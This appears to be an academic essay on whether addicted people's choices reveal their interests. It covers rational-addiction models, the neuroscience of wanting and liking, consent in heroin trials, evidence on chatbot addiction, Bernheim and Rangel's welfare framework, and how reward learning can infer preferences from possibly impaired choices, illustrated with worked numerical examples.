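The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy gave the answer least favourable to discounting. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), they model an addicted person as someone who foresees the consequences of each option and chooses the best plan for his whole life. His satisfaction depends on what he consumes now and on a stock of past consumption, which grows when he consumes and fades when he doesn't. In simplified form:

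S(next) = (1 − δ) × S(now) + c

S is the stock, c is current consumption and δ is the share of the stock that fades each period. In a harmful addiction, a larger stock makes the person worse off overall but increases what he gains by consuming again rather than abstaining.

An invented example shows how this can produce a miserable but rational gambler. Suppose that a night without gambling is worth −2S to Daniel and a night with gambling is worth 2 − S, where S is the strength of his habit. Each night of gambling also strengthens the habit, which lowers his later satisfaction by 4. If he has no habit, S is 0, so gambling is worth 2 and abstaining is worth 0. He would gain 2 tonight and lose 4 later, so he abstains. If S is 5, gambling is worth −3 and abstaining is worth −10. He would gain 7 tonight and lose 4 later, so he gambles. He would be better off if he had never started, but gambling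 is now his best option.

In Becker and Murphy's model, a rational person can get into this position when an event such as divorce or unemployment makes consumption temporarily more valuable. If the model is right, Daniel's gambling expresses his own informed judgement, and there is no reason to discount it.

The model predicts that people will cut down before an expected price rise. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), the economists Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi found that smokers did cut down after legislators had announced a tax increase but before it took effect. But they also showed that the result fits a different model, in which smokers look ahead but still give too much weight to the present, so they smoke more than they themselves would like. The finding is good evidence that addicted people can think about the future, but it doesn't show that they approve of what they are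 doing.

In a 1993 paper, *The Neural Basis of Drug Craving*, the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge distinguished *liking* from *wanting*, which usually go together. Liking is the pleasure a thing gives, while wanting, in their technical sense, is the pull of the thing and its cues. They argue that repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system more sensitive to drug cues, so that wanting grows even if liking doesn't. Economists have since built a model of cue-triggered mistakes on this idea.

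Much of the evidence comes from rodents, whose facial reactions to sweet tastes serve as a measure of liking. Berridge and Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in one part of rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food but still showed the usual signs of pleasure when the researchers put sugar in their mouths. In a 2003 experiment by Susana Peciña and colleagues, mice with unusually high dopamine levels ran faster towards a sweet reward but showed no greater pleasure in eating it. Suggestive evidence also comes from people who take dopamine-boosting drugs for Parkinson's disease. Some start to gamble compulsively, and the urge often subsides when doctors reduce the dose.

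If wanting and liking can separate in this way, a feed that learns from viewing time may learn what draws people in rather than what they enjoy. A thumbs-up is probably closer to liking, but liking isn't a measure of interests either, since Ruth could enjoy every clip and still be right to wish she had gone to bed. The theory also doesn't show that her wanting and liking have separated. She gave one clip a thumbs-up, and most of the research concerns drugs and food, not videos of other people gambling. Even if she felt a strong urge to keep watching, she may have been able to resist it.

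The psychologist Gene Heyman thinks addicted people keep the power to choose. In *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), he draws on surveys of the general population in which most people who had ever been dependent on drugs had stopped, usually without treatment. People often gave ordinary reasons for stopping, such as money, work or children. Lee Robins and her colleagues had similarly found that only about one in eight American soldiers who became addicted to heroin and other narcotics in Vietnam became addicted again, even briefly, within three years of coming home. Heyman argues that clinicians get too bleak a picture because the patients they see are less likely than others to recover on their own.

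Heyman's explanation is that people can make each choice voluntarily and still end up with a life they would not choose. In the invented example, if Daniel considers only the current night, gambling always beats abstaining, by 2 points when he has no habit and by 7 when S is 5. If he always chooses this way, he ends up with nights worth −3 when he could have had nights worth 0. The rational addict in Becker and Murphy's model would have taken the later losses into account. Heyman's addict can do this too, and he comes to stop because he sometimes does.

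Hanna Pickard, a philosopher who has also worked with patients, agrees that addicted people retain a good deal of control. In laboratory studies, people dependent on cocaine often turn down a dose for a modest sum of money, and many patients use less when a clinic gives them vouchers for drug-free urine samples. *The Purpose in Chronic Addiction* (2012) argues that people who don't stop often have other psychiatric problems and use drugs to relieve severe distress, though they also face strong, habitual desires that take effort to resist. If Daniel gambles because it is the only hour of the day when he doesn't think about his debts, a system that models him as simply out of control won't account for that reason.

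This evidence rules out the view that addiction generally removes choice, but some of an addicted person's choices may still be impaired. Someone who responds to a voucher in a clinic may have much less control alone at night, and someone who stops after five years may have tried and failed on many nights before that. On the legal test, an addict as Heyman describes him would usually have capacity, because he can weigh the long-term consequences even when he doesn't. Robinson and Berridge's theory makes incapacity more plausible, but only at moments when the urge is so strong that he can't use what he knows.

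### Whether heroin users can consent to heroin

Medical researchers faced this problem when they began to study heroin prescription. Clinics in several countries have given supervised doses of pharmaceutical heroin to long-term users whom other treatments had not helped. To run a trial, researchers need informed consent from people who are addicted to the drug being offered.

The philosopher Louis Charland doubted that researchers could get valid consent from people addicted to heroin for trials that offer them the drug. In *Cynthia's Dilemma* (2002), he pointed out that standard descriptions of heroin addiction include a loss of the ability to resist the drug. If someone can't refuse heroin, researchers can't learn much from her agreeing to take it. Charland accepted that she might understand the trial perfectly well, but he thought her values were the problem, because addiction could have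 reorganised them around getting the drug. He concluded that researchers shouldn't presume that these volunteers are competent to consent.

Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu replied in *Addiction and Autonomy* (2006). They argued that volunteers are likely to be sober when they approach a research team, and that the desire for heroin is strong but resistible. They compared it to other strong appetites, which don't normally prevent people from giving consent. They also rejected the idea that a harmful choice must be compulsive, for much the same reason that the law doesn't treat an unwise decision as proof of incapacity.

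In *Heroin Addiction and Voluntary Choice* (2013), Edmund Henden accepted the evidence that heroin users can resist the drug, but he still agreed with Charland that researchers should not presume they are competent to consent to a trial that provides it. He was concerned about what users believe their options are. Someone who is poor and isolated and has failed to quit many times may see no realistic alternative to the trial, and this could make her consent less than voluntary even if her craving is manageable.

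Neil Levy, in *Addiction, Autonomy, and Informed Consent* (2016), argued that addiction impairs autonomy, but only in particular situations, when addicted people choose against their real preferences. In his view, an appointment to discuss a trial isn't one of those situations, so a heroin user can consent to the programme on a calm morning even if she couldn't refuse a dose that someone put in front of her that night.

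Levy's reply seems the most convincing, because joining a trial and taking a dose are different decisions. A trial offers a reliable supply, medical supervision and less need to steal or deal, and a clear-headed person could want all of these. Charland's argument would also be hard to limit to heroin. If the definition of addiction were enough to show that a volunteer can't competently accept heroin, it would be unclear why her consent to methadone or rehab should count as competent.

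His point about values is harder to answer. The legal test requires someone to judge whether a person is weighing her losses, and an assessor who thinks she cares too little about them may conclude that she can't weigh them. This would bring back the circularity that the test was supposed to avoid, and Frankfurt's willing addict poses the same problem. The best protection is probably evidence that doesn't depend on sharing the person's values, such as whether she can describe what she stands to lose and whether she ever chooses differently when she stands to lose more.

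### Whether chatbot addiction exists

Psychiatrists recognise a few addictions that don't involve a drug. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a 2026 review, notes that the current American diagnostic manual includes gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study. The World Health Organization's classification includes both gambling and gaming disorders. Daniel may well have a recognised disorder. Neither manual has a diagnosis for watching other people gamble, as Ruth does, or for heavy use of a chatbot. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another 2026 review, shows that researchers who study chatbots often use the language of addiction anyway.

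Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, argue that the borrowing is justified. They collected 794 posts and comments about addictive chatbot use from 14 Reddit forums and kept the 334 in which people described their own addictive use. They coded these for symptoms, mainly using the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of behavioural addiction: preoccupation, mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict with other activities, and relapse.

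Of the 334 entries, 197 reported symptoms. Preoccupation appeared in 109, conflict in 63, relapse in 45 and withdrawal in 38. One person kept deleting their ChatGPT account but couldn't stay away. People tended to broaden their use, for instance by opening more conversations or using the chatbot for more kinds of task, but the researchers didn't find tolerance in the usual sense of needing more and more time.

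They also sorted many of the entries into three types. The largest group, with 125 entries, was about people becoming absorbed in fictional worlds they created with the chatbot. Another 86 were about emotional attachment to a chatbot companion, and 13 were about compulsive question-and-answer sessions. The researchers attribute much of the appeal to how easily people can get exactly what they ask for. They also criticise some of the design, including a Character.AI message that told people deleting their accounts they would lose "the love that we shared". Such a message may make it harder to leave, but under the legal test it is outside pressure, and giving in to it doesn't by itself mean that someone lacks capacity.

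The researchers selected people who already described themselves as addicted to chatbots, so the study can't show how common the addiction is, and it isn't surprising that many reported symptoms. Relapse, the symptom that bears most directly on loss of control, appeared in about 13% of the entries. The researchers didn't interview the writers or compare them with equally heavy users who were content. The three coders agreed well, but this shows only that they read the posts in similar ways. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (UBC News, 2026), the university's account of the research, acknowledges that AI addiction isn't yet a clinical diagnosis, though it also quotes the senior researcher's complaint that some colleagues deny there is a real problem.

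A Drexel University study of 318 Reddit posts by self-identified teenagers has similar limits, since the writers had all chosen to post publicly on one forum about one product. Cohen reports in *Rising dependence on AI chatbots sparks concern among teens* that the researchers found examples of all six components, including tolerance, among users of Character.AI. About 19% of the posts expressed frustration with the writer's own use, and 4.7% described deleting and then reinstalling the app.

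A critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, was more sceptical, concluding that 12 original studies of people's relationships with robots and chatbots don't establish a distinct behavioural addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the reviewers examined what each of the studies, ten peer-reviewed and two preprints, had measured. Problematic use involves losing control, letting the habit crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm. Enjoying a chatbot's company, or relying on it for reassurance, isn't a disorder.

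This review also has weaknesses. The records of the original database search didn't survive, so the reviewers had to verify their sources afterwards, and they don't claim the set is complete. The review covers work published or posted up to 2025, which leaves out the study by Shen and her colleagues. It therefore shows that the earlier evidence was thin, but it doesn't rule out chatbot addiction.

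Researchers' measures of chatbot addiction also have problems. In *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025), Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux count at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on criteria for substance use disorders, and warn against treating everyday behaviour as a disease. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* adds that some scales may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence. A programmer who gets anxious when the chatbot goes down an hour before a deadline could appear to be in withdrawal. Hours of use don't show whether someone is addicted either. According to *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, people with similar amounts of use may be casually enjoying the chatbot or giving it a central role in managing distress.

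Shen and her colleagues have good evidence that some people use chatbots in ways they regret and find hard to stop. The sceptics can accept this and still deny that anyone has identified a separate disorder. Designers don't need to wait for this dispute to be settled, because even an established diagnosis wouldn't prove incapacity, and a person without one can lack capacity temporarily, for example when she is drunk. If someone says she wants to use a chatbot less but her use keeps rising, that conflict is a reason to doubt that her use shows what she wants, even without a diagnosis.

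### What a system can observe

An app has far less evidence than a doctor who can talk to a patient and examine her. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) think it can still help without diagnosing anyone. They propose that AI systems look for vulnerable situations rather than vulnerable people, and let each assessment expire when the situation ends. This fits the legal rule that capacity applies to one decision at one time. Their signs that someone's decision-making may be impaired or under pressure include delegating important choices to the system, seeking confirmation and hints of coercion. These are weak signs of incapacity, since competent people often ask for confirmation. They may be enough to justify a change of tone or an extra question, which is mostly how Xu and colleagues want to use them.

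Applied to Ruth's app, the legal test divides up as follows.

| Part of the test | What the app can observe | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Whether she can explain the likely consequences in her own words, if the app asks | Whether she understands them at all, if it has only her viewing record |
| Retaining | Whether her answers a few minutes later still reflect the explanation | Whether she forgot it or chose to ignore it |
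| Using or weighing | Whether her choices change with the costs, and whether she keeps trying to stop and failing | Whether she can't weigh the costs or simply doesn't mind them |
| Communicating | Whether she types a request or changes a setting | Whether silence means anything |
| Cause | The time, the length of the session and perhaps a change in how she types | Whether alcohol, illness, craving, tiredness or ordinary taste explains the choice |

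Communication is usually the only ability an app can observe from behaviour alone. The app can learn something about understanding and retention by asking the user. How the user weighs information, and why they weigh it that way, are the hardest to observe and matter most in addiction.

Suppose Ruth can type messages to the app that runs her feed. At one in the morning, after an hour of slot-machine clips, she types "I want to stop". The presumption of capacity applies to this statement as to any other, and nothing in it suggests that she can't understand or weigh what she is asking for. If she then watches for another half an hour, she may have trouble carrying out her decision, but that doesn't show she was unable to make it. The app has reason to trust the request and give less weight to the viewing. But if she types it in a panic because she believes one more clip will empty her bank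 account, the app should correct her mistake and ask again.

On another night the app asks whether she wants to keep gambling clips in her feed, and she answers, "leave it on, I enjoy it". She has communicated a choice and given a reason. Her reason is evidence against the suggestion that she is drawn to clips she gets nothing from, but it doesn't show whether she has considered the lost sleep. The app could remind her that she asked for fewer of these clips on Tuesday and that she has been up past one on three nights this week. If she says that she knows and would still rather watch, that is some evidence that she has weighed the information, and her decision to stay up is at most unwise. If she gives the same answer whatever the app tells her, she may be unable to weigh the information, or she may just be tired of being asked.

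"Show me more betting tips" concerns a different decision. Watching clips takes up Ruth's time, but tips may lead her to place bets, so the foreseeable consequences include losing money. She would need to understand that bookmakers build a margin into their odds and that some tipsters earn commission on their followers' losses. The app can explain this, but the request doesn't show whether she wants to bet or is only curious, how much she could afford to lose, or whether she has been drinking. If she understands the explanation and still asks for tips, the request alone is no basis for calling her choice impaired. Insisting that a losing team is due a win wouldn't be enough either, because many people with full capacity make the same mistake about chance.

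## Excluding choices by the circumstances in which they were made

The legal test establishes whether a person could make one decision at one time. Economists who evaluate taxes and pension rules face a related problem when someone chooses one thing in one setting and the opposite in another, because they usually infer what is good for people from what people choose. The most developed rule for such cases comes from Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who began by studying addiction.

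### Mistakes triggered by cues

*Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) proposes that addicted people's drug use is often a mistake, that experience with a drug makes them sensitive to cues that trigger more mistakes, and that they know this and try to manage it.

The model builds on Robinson and Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking. *From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) explains the mechanism through experiments in which animals, often monkeys, saw a cue a few seconds before a reward. At first the animals' dopamine system responded to the reward. After more trials it responded to the cue instead, and more strongly when the coming reward was larger, so it seemed to be forecasting pleasure. Addictive drugs also act on this system directly, which pushes the forecast far above the pleasure that follows. A person can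 resist the resulting urge by thinking about the consequences, but can't consciously correct the forecast.

In the model, a person is always in one of two modes. In the cold mode he chooses what he prefers, taking into account how he may behave later. In the hot mode he takes the drug regardless of his preferences. Past use and a way of life that exposes him to cues both make the hot mode more likely.

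Such a person might give up options, as an invented example shows. Suppose Daniel values an evening with his phone at 5 and an evening without it at 3, and a lapse into gambling lowers the evening's value by 10. If the chance of entering the hot mode is 40% with the phone and 10% without it, an evening with the phone is worth 5 − 4 = 1 on average and an evening without it is worth 3 − 1 = 2, so he does better to leave the phone with a neighbour. In Becker and Murphy's model he would have no reason to do this, because he would gamble only when gambling was his best option. Yet some people do give up options, by checking into locked clinics or taking a medicine that makes them ill if they drink.

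Because people in the hot mode use a drug at any price, Bernheim and Rangel warn that taxing it can be counterproductive. They see more promise in removing cues, for example by limiting advertising.

The voucher studies show that a mode in which nobody ever resists is a simplification. The mechanism also fits drugs better than videos. A drug acts directly on the forecasting system, whereas a slot-machine clip reaches it only through what Ruth sees and hears, which is how the system normally learns. Bernheim and Rangel say it is debated whether television and internet use are addictive. Their evidence gives a reason to discount a heroin user's choices when he is surrounded by reminders of heroin, but little reason to discount Ruth's viewing.

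### When one option is unambiguously better

The 2004 model assumes that a person has preferences that her choices in the hot mode depart from. Bernheim and Rangel later dropped this assumption in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; published in a journal in 2009). They define what is better for a person directly by what she chooses, and take no view on what lies behind her choices.

In their framework a *choice situation* has two parts. One is the set of available options, X. The other, d, is an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but that an evaluator doesn't treat as part of what the person gets. Examples are the time of choosing and which option is the default. C(X, d) stands for whatever the person is willing to choose in that situation, and G for the collection of situations that count as evidence. The central definition is then:

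x P* y if, in every situation (X, d) in G where both x and y are available, y is not in C(X, d)

In words, x is unambiguously better than y if the person never chooses y when she could have x.

Bernheim and Rangel separate options from conditions by considering what would change if someone else chose for the person. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. The time at which Ruth chooses no longer applies if an app chooses for her, so it belongs to the conditions. Hunger belongs to the option because it changes what eating is like. By the same reasoning, Ruth's tiredness belongs to the option to the extent that it changes what watching is like, while autoplay is a condition of choosing.

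Suppose Ruth can either stop watching videos at midnight or watch one more. At noon, she chooses in the settings to stop at midnight. At midnight, with autoplay about to start the next clip, she chooses to watch one more. The options are the same both times, but the verdict depends on which choices belong to G.

| Situations that count | What Ruth chooses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Noon and midnight | "Stop" at noon, "one more video" at midnight | No ranking |
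| Noon only | "Stop" | "Stop" is better |
| Midnight only | "One more video" | "One more video" is better |

With both choices in G, Ruth sometimes picks each option over the other, so neither is unambiguously better. Bernheim and Rangel describe how people might argue for breaking the tie. Some would trust the earlier choice because it is made too far ahead for lapses of self-control to affect it, while others would trust the later one because people fully appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. The pattern of choices is the same on either view, so we can't use it to decide between them.

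The definition can still rank some options when Ruth's noon and midnight choices conflict. Suppose the app also lets her set the length of a session in advance. At noon she would rather stop than watch for thirty minutes, and would rather watch for thirty minutes than ninety. At midnight she would rather watch for thirty minutes than ninety, and would rather watch for ninety than stop. She never chooses ninety minutes when thirty are available, so thirty minutes is unambiguously better than ninety. Designers could act on this without deciding whether to trust her noon choices or her midnight ones.

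But Ruth reached ninety minutes on Tuesday night one clip at a time, rather than by picking that total from a menu. If those separate decisions count, she did end up with ninety minutes when she could have had thirty. Bernheim and Rangel consider excluding such staged choices because they don't express a single coherent view of the whole session. The difficulty, as they acknowledge, is that any behaviour looks coherent if an analyst examines a small enough piece of it.

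They prove that their definition never ranks options in a circle, so nobody who follows it can be led through a series of supposed improvements back to where she started. They also prove that it never ranks an option below another in the same set if the person chose it from that set in a situation that counts, and that it ranks the most pairs of any rule with this property. The first result requires knowing what she would choose from every finite set of options. No app observes all these choices, so designers would have to fill the gaps with a model of her behaviour.

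The second result implies that designers who count both of Ruth's choices can't claim either that stopping her at midnight makes her better off or that keeping her there does. To claim either, they have to give a reason for excluding one of the two choices.

### What justifies an exclusion

Bernheim and Rangel's main reason for excluding a choice is that the person misperceived the options. She may have attended to only a few of them, failed to remember a relevant fact, forecast the consequences wrongly, or learned too slowly from experience. In one of their examples, a man chooses x when someone describes the alternatives aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. If he received the written part in a dark room, they would go by his choice of x, and they don't need to know what x and y are to decide this.

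Another example is the American visitor to Britain who looks only to the left before stepping into the road, though she knows that traffic comes from the right. Her choice is suspect because she wasn't attending to something she knew. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation that the person contradicts in situations that aren't suspect. Misperception alone doesn't make a choice a mistake under this definition. If Ruth thinks it is eleven o'clock when it is midnight, but would watch another video either way, she hasn't made a mistake.

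In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim restates the idea by separating two kinds of judgement. His character Norma likes bananas best and pears least. She is offered a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears, and picks the yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. Her mistake is in her *indirect* judgement about the boxes, which she cares about only for what is inside, and not in her *direct* judgement about which fruit she prefers. Bernheim argues that behavioural economics has shown many indirect judgements to be faulty but no direct ones. In his view, an analyst who says that Norma likes something too much is only disagreeing with her about what makes a good life.

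Evidence of misperception lets designers avoid the circular argument about Daniel, which used his gambling as proof that he was impaired and his impairment as proof that gambling was bad for him, because researchers can collect this evidence before deciding which option is better. Bernheim points out the same circularity in economics, where some researchers identify mistakes by their conflict with "true preferences" and then infer true preferences from choices that aren't mistaken.

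The app could ask Ruth at midnight how long she thinks she has been watching. Suppose she says twenty minutes, but it has been eighty. The app tells her, shows her a stop button as prominent as the next clip, and asks whether she wants to keep watching. If she now stops, there is good reason to exclude the choice she made under autoplay, and her remaining choices agree. If she carries on, misjudging the time doesn't explain her behaviour. She could still be wrong about something else, such as how tired she will be at work, but the app would need evidence of that too.

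The bad effects of a choice don't qualify as evidence of this kind, and neither does anyone's disapproval. Ruth may lose sleep, and her sister may think gambling clips are a stupid way to spend an evening, but neither fact shows that Ruth misjudged what she was choosing. Regret, such as "I wish I hadn't", isn't sufficient either. Bernheim and Rangel would accept a person's own report of a mistake if she says that she overlooked or misunderstood something, such as "I thought it was about half past eleven".

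Bernheim and Rangel also consider letting the person decide which of her choices should count. Ruth could declare at noon that her noon choices take priority. But she would be as far from the videos then as when she made the disputed choice, so her declaration can't show that distance improves her judgement. A further choice about the declaration would raise the same question. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to settle the matter with Frankfurt's second-order volitions, because in their framework a choice about which desire should win is just another choice, and it may add to the conflict.

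Counting how often each choice was made doesn't work any better. If Ruth watches late on most nights and changed the setting once, a count would favour the viewing. But the afternoon she changed the setting may have been the only time she thought about the whole week. Bernheim and Rangel point out more generally that a rare situation can be unusually good for making decisions.

Bernheim and Rangel's standard is hardest to apply to addiction. Their 2005 article quotes an account of a man who rushed out to find heroin, knowing it would be disastrous for him. He understood his options in the ordinary sense, but they would exclude his choice because a process in his brain forecast the reward wrongly. They would rely instead on choices he made away from the cues, such as advance commitments. This extends misperception from a person's beliefs to the predictions of an unconscious process. Neuroscientists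 may have evidence of such a process for heroin, but an app can't observe it in a user.

In a footnote to the later paper, Bernheim and Rangel say they would also consider impairments that prevent people from carrying out what they want to do, which suggests a more natural reason for excluding a choice. This could cover the heroin user, and perhaps Ruth on the night she types "I want to stop" and then watches for another half hour. The evidence would have to show that she was trying to stop and failing, not that she had changed her mind.

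When hard evidence is missing, Bernheim and Rangel would let analysts provisionally label a situation suspect and then check whether their conclusion depends on excluding it. An app's designers could do the same for autoplay after midnight. In the two-option example, the conclusion depends entirely on excluding those choices, so the designers would at least know that they had to justify the exclusion.

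Some people think that even a well-informed choice shouldn't be final. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020), accepts a working presumption in favour of people's choices but would let evidence about their welfare rebut it. People may die early or become seriously ill for something that isn't nearly worth it. If Daniel knows exactly what he has lost, forecasts the next session accurately and still wants to gamble, Bernheim's standard gives no reason to exclude his choice, but Sunstein's might allow someone to intervene. That would require a standard of what is good for Daniel other than his idealised choice.

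### Whether there is a rational self to recover

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise the whole project of correcting people's choices in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that behavioural welfare economists, including Bernheim and Rangel, implicitly treat each person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has stable preferences, the shell distorts them before they become choices, and the economists' task is to remove the distortion. But psychologists have found no such agent, and the economists don't explain what mental process would give it consistent preferences.

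Their central example is a cafeteria customer whose choice between cake and fruit depends on how the counter displays them. They then imagine a customer with the same feelings but perfect information, attention and self-control. They see no reason why this customer's choice must stop depending on the display. Seeing the cake may simply make him want it more, which is not an error of reasoning.

The same could be true of Ruth. Suppose she knows the time, accurately predicts how tired she will be on Wednesday and reasons flawlessly. She might still want to stop when she thinks about it at noon, and want another video when she has just finished one. Then neither choice distorts the other, and no further set of preferences would show which is really hers.

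The objection is strong against the 2004 model, which does assume underlying preferences. In their 2005 article, Bernheim and Rangel describe the brain's two decision processes as two ways of forecasting the same experiences, one fast and crude and the other slow and flexible, and deny that they are competing selves. This answers the charge that they have divided the person in two, but it doesn't explain why the experiences should produce one consistent ranking of everything the person could do.

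Their later framework is less exposed because it doesn't require a consistent ranking. If Ruth's noon and midnight choices both pass the test for misperception, they both count and the conflict remains. Bernheim goes further in 2016, calling true preferences a fiction. He describes being troubled by money, pleased about his work, worried about a relative and annoyed by a mosquito bite, all at once, without any overall feeling of how well he is doing. He weighs these feelings only when he has to make a choice or answer a question, and the weights can vary with the context. If someone would sell an object for $3 in one setting and $5 in another, and neither setting is suspect, Bernheim concludes only that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

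This is a good reply, but it makes the rule less useful for the cases that most worry designers. Critics of late-night feeds usually want to conclude that people should be able to stop, and many would appeal to what users "really" want. Bernheim can support that conclusion only if the midnight choice rests on a misunderstanding. If a clear-headed user wants different things at different hours, his framework does not settle the question.

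It is also unclear who decides which differences matter. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that attempts to clean up preferences take their standards from outside the theory of preference. A ranking of options doesn't determine what counts as full information or which conditions are ancillary. The paper mentions addiction as an ancillary condition that leads economists to exclude choices, which isn't quite how the framework works. Choosing calmly at noon is also an ancillary condition, and Bernheim and Rangel exclude a choice only when something is wrong with how the person processed information. But the criticism is correct. Deciding that misreading the clock disqualifies Ruth's choice and a strong desire doesn't is a judgement about what deserves respect, not a finding about her.

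Bernheim and Rangel partly accept this. They allow that analysts may separate options from conditions differently, and say that their framework then shows where the analysts disagree. Edelman and colleagues more ambitiously want a structured description of people's values that would distinguish, for example, a wish for connection from compulsive scrolling. They acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical. Until it produces a usable method, a narrow test for misperception has the advantage that a company and its critics can check it against the same evidence.

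### A setting is also a choice

Ruth also made her request for less gambling content under particular conditions: in the afternoon, on a page somebody had designed, with certain options shown and one selected by default. The framework gives a choice no special status for being explicit, so her request could fail the same test as her viewing. Suppose she believed the setting would hide only casino advertisements, but it also removes the poker lessons she watches with her brother. Designers should then exclude her request because she misunderstood what she was choosing, even though she made it more calmly and deliberately than she chose what to watch.

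Before excluding either of two choices, designers should check that they really conflict. In the noon and midnight example, Ruth chose twice between the same two options. On Tuesday, she chose between kinds of feed in the settings, then at night chose among the clips her feed offered. Someone can want few gambling clips in her feed and still watch the ones that appear. If the setting is Ruth's only recorded choice between feeds, the app can follow it and give her viewing no weight in deciding which kind of feed she wants, without having to show that she was impaired at midnight.

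That conclusion depends on the evidence for it. Ruth might have chosen a different feed if the app had asked her at midnight. If she goes back to the settings at one in the morning and asks for more gambling content, her two choices directly conflict. The app would then need evidence that she misunderstood something on one of the two occasions, and the late hour alone wouldn't be enough.

Bernheim bases his framework on choices. Where nobody has observed what people choose when they are correctly informed, he uses reports of well-being and similar evidence to work out what they would choose. On this view, if Ruth says in a survey that she would like to see fewer gambling clips, her answer helps to predict how she would use a setting that worked. Once she has such a setting and understands it, how she uses it is better evidence than her survey answer.

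## Inferring reward from behaviour that may be impaired

Bernheim and Rangel's rule either counts a choice or excludes it. Reward learning usually keeps every choice and uses a choice model to estimate how much each one reveals about the person's preferences. Designers who suspect that some of Ruth's choices are impaired can account for this in the model, so that her late-night viewing counts for less but is not excluded. But the result can depend heavily on how many of her choices they assume are impaired, and her behaviour doesn't show how many are.

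### The standard choice model

The usual model treats people as noisily rational, which means that they pick better options more often but not always. If R(a) is the reward of an action a, or how good it is by the person's own standards, then:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × R(a))

In words, the probability that she takes an action is proportional to e (about 2.718) raised to the power of β times its reward. For a choice between two options, A and B, we can rearrange this to work backwards from behaviour to reward:

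R(A) − R(B) = ln(P(A) / P(B)) / β

The number β (beta) measures how closely her choices follow her rewards. If β is 0, she picks at random. If A's reward is higher by 1, she picks A 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3. As β grows without limit, her chance of making a mistake approaches zero.

Behaviour reveals only β multiplied by the difference in reward. Someone who usually picks A may slightly prefer it and choose carefully (high β), or strongly prefer it and choose carelessly (low β). Fixing β at 1 sets the units of reward and can't change which option has the higher inferred reward.

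The model allows for mistakes, but only random ones that become rarer as more is at stake. If a craving pushes someone towards the same option every time, the model treats the craving as a preference.

Suppose the app often lets Ruth choose between a gambling clip (A) and something else (B), and she picks A 80% of the time. If β = 1 and none of her choices are impaired, her reward for A is higher than her reward for B by ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.39.

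Now suppose that half of her choices are impaired, and that she picks A in 95% of those whatever she thinks of it. The impaired choices account for 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 of the overall 0.80. The remaining 0.325 comes from the other half, so she picks A in 65% of her unimpaired choices, and A is better by ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. If 70% of her choices are impaired, they account for 0.665 and the other 30% for 0.135, so she picks A in only 45% of her unimpaired choices, and B is better.

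| Share of choices assumed impaired | How often she picks A when unimpaired | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | A is better by 1.39 |
| Half | 65% | A is better by 0.62 |
| 70% | 45% | B is better by 0.20 |

The order of the two options flips when the assumed share of impaired choices passes two thirds. Every row uses the same data and fits Ruth's behaviour perfectly, so recording another thousand choices of the same kind wouldn't show which row is right. The 95% rate at which she picks A when impaired is also an assumption. If that rate were 80%, the estimate would stay at 1.39 however many choices were impaired.

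Designers can tell from the times of her choices that something changes, but not which choices to trust. Suppose half of the choices were in the afternoon, when she picked A 65% of the time, and half were at night, when she picked it 95% of the time. If she is impaired at night, A is better by 0.62. If she is clear-headed at night and an unfounded fear of addiction distorts her afternoon choices, A is better by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94.

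### Modelling false beliefs and temptation

A choice model can represent particular kinds of error instead of assuming that some general share of choices are bad. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for plans that people later abandon. Its example is someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values.

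Their model handles false beliefs by representing what a person thinks is true as probabilities, which she updates as she sees more. It assumes she picks actions that look good given those beliefs. If she walks to a noodle shop that has closed, the model can infer that she wanted noodles and didn't know about the closure.

To handle abandoned plans, they use *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply the reward's weight falls with delay.

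Suppose another hour of clips at midnight gives Ruth a reward of 4 straight away and a reward of −10, from tiredness, at eight the next morning. Let k be 1 and measure delay in hours. At midnight the hour looks worth 4 − 10/9 = 2.89, so she watches. At noon, twelve hours earlier, it looks worth 4/13 − 10/21 = −0.17, so she would rather not watch. The rewards are the same in both cases, but at noon both are discounted and at midnight only the tiredness is. A learner that assumed her midnight choice reflected her interests would infer that the extra hour was good for her, although the undiscounted total is −6.

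People also differ in how well they foresee this. Evans and his co-authors imagine a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice is *naive*, so she expects her later self to weigh things as she does now. She sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth is *sophisticated* and predicts that she would do the same, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Her detour works like an advance commitment, and it makes sense only if she wants to reach the café and expects to be tempted on the way.

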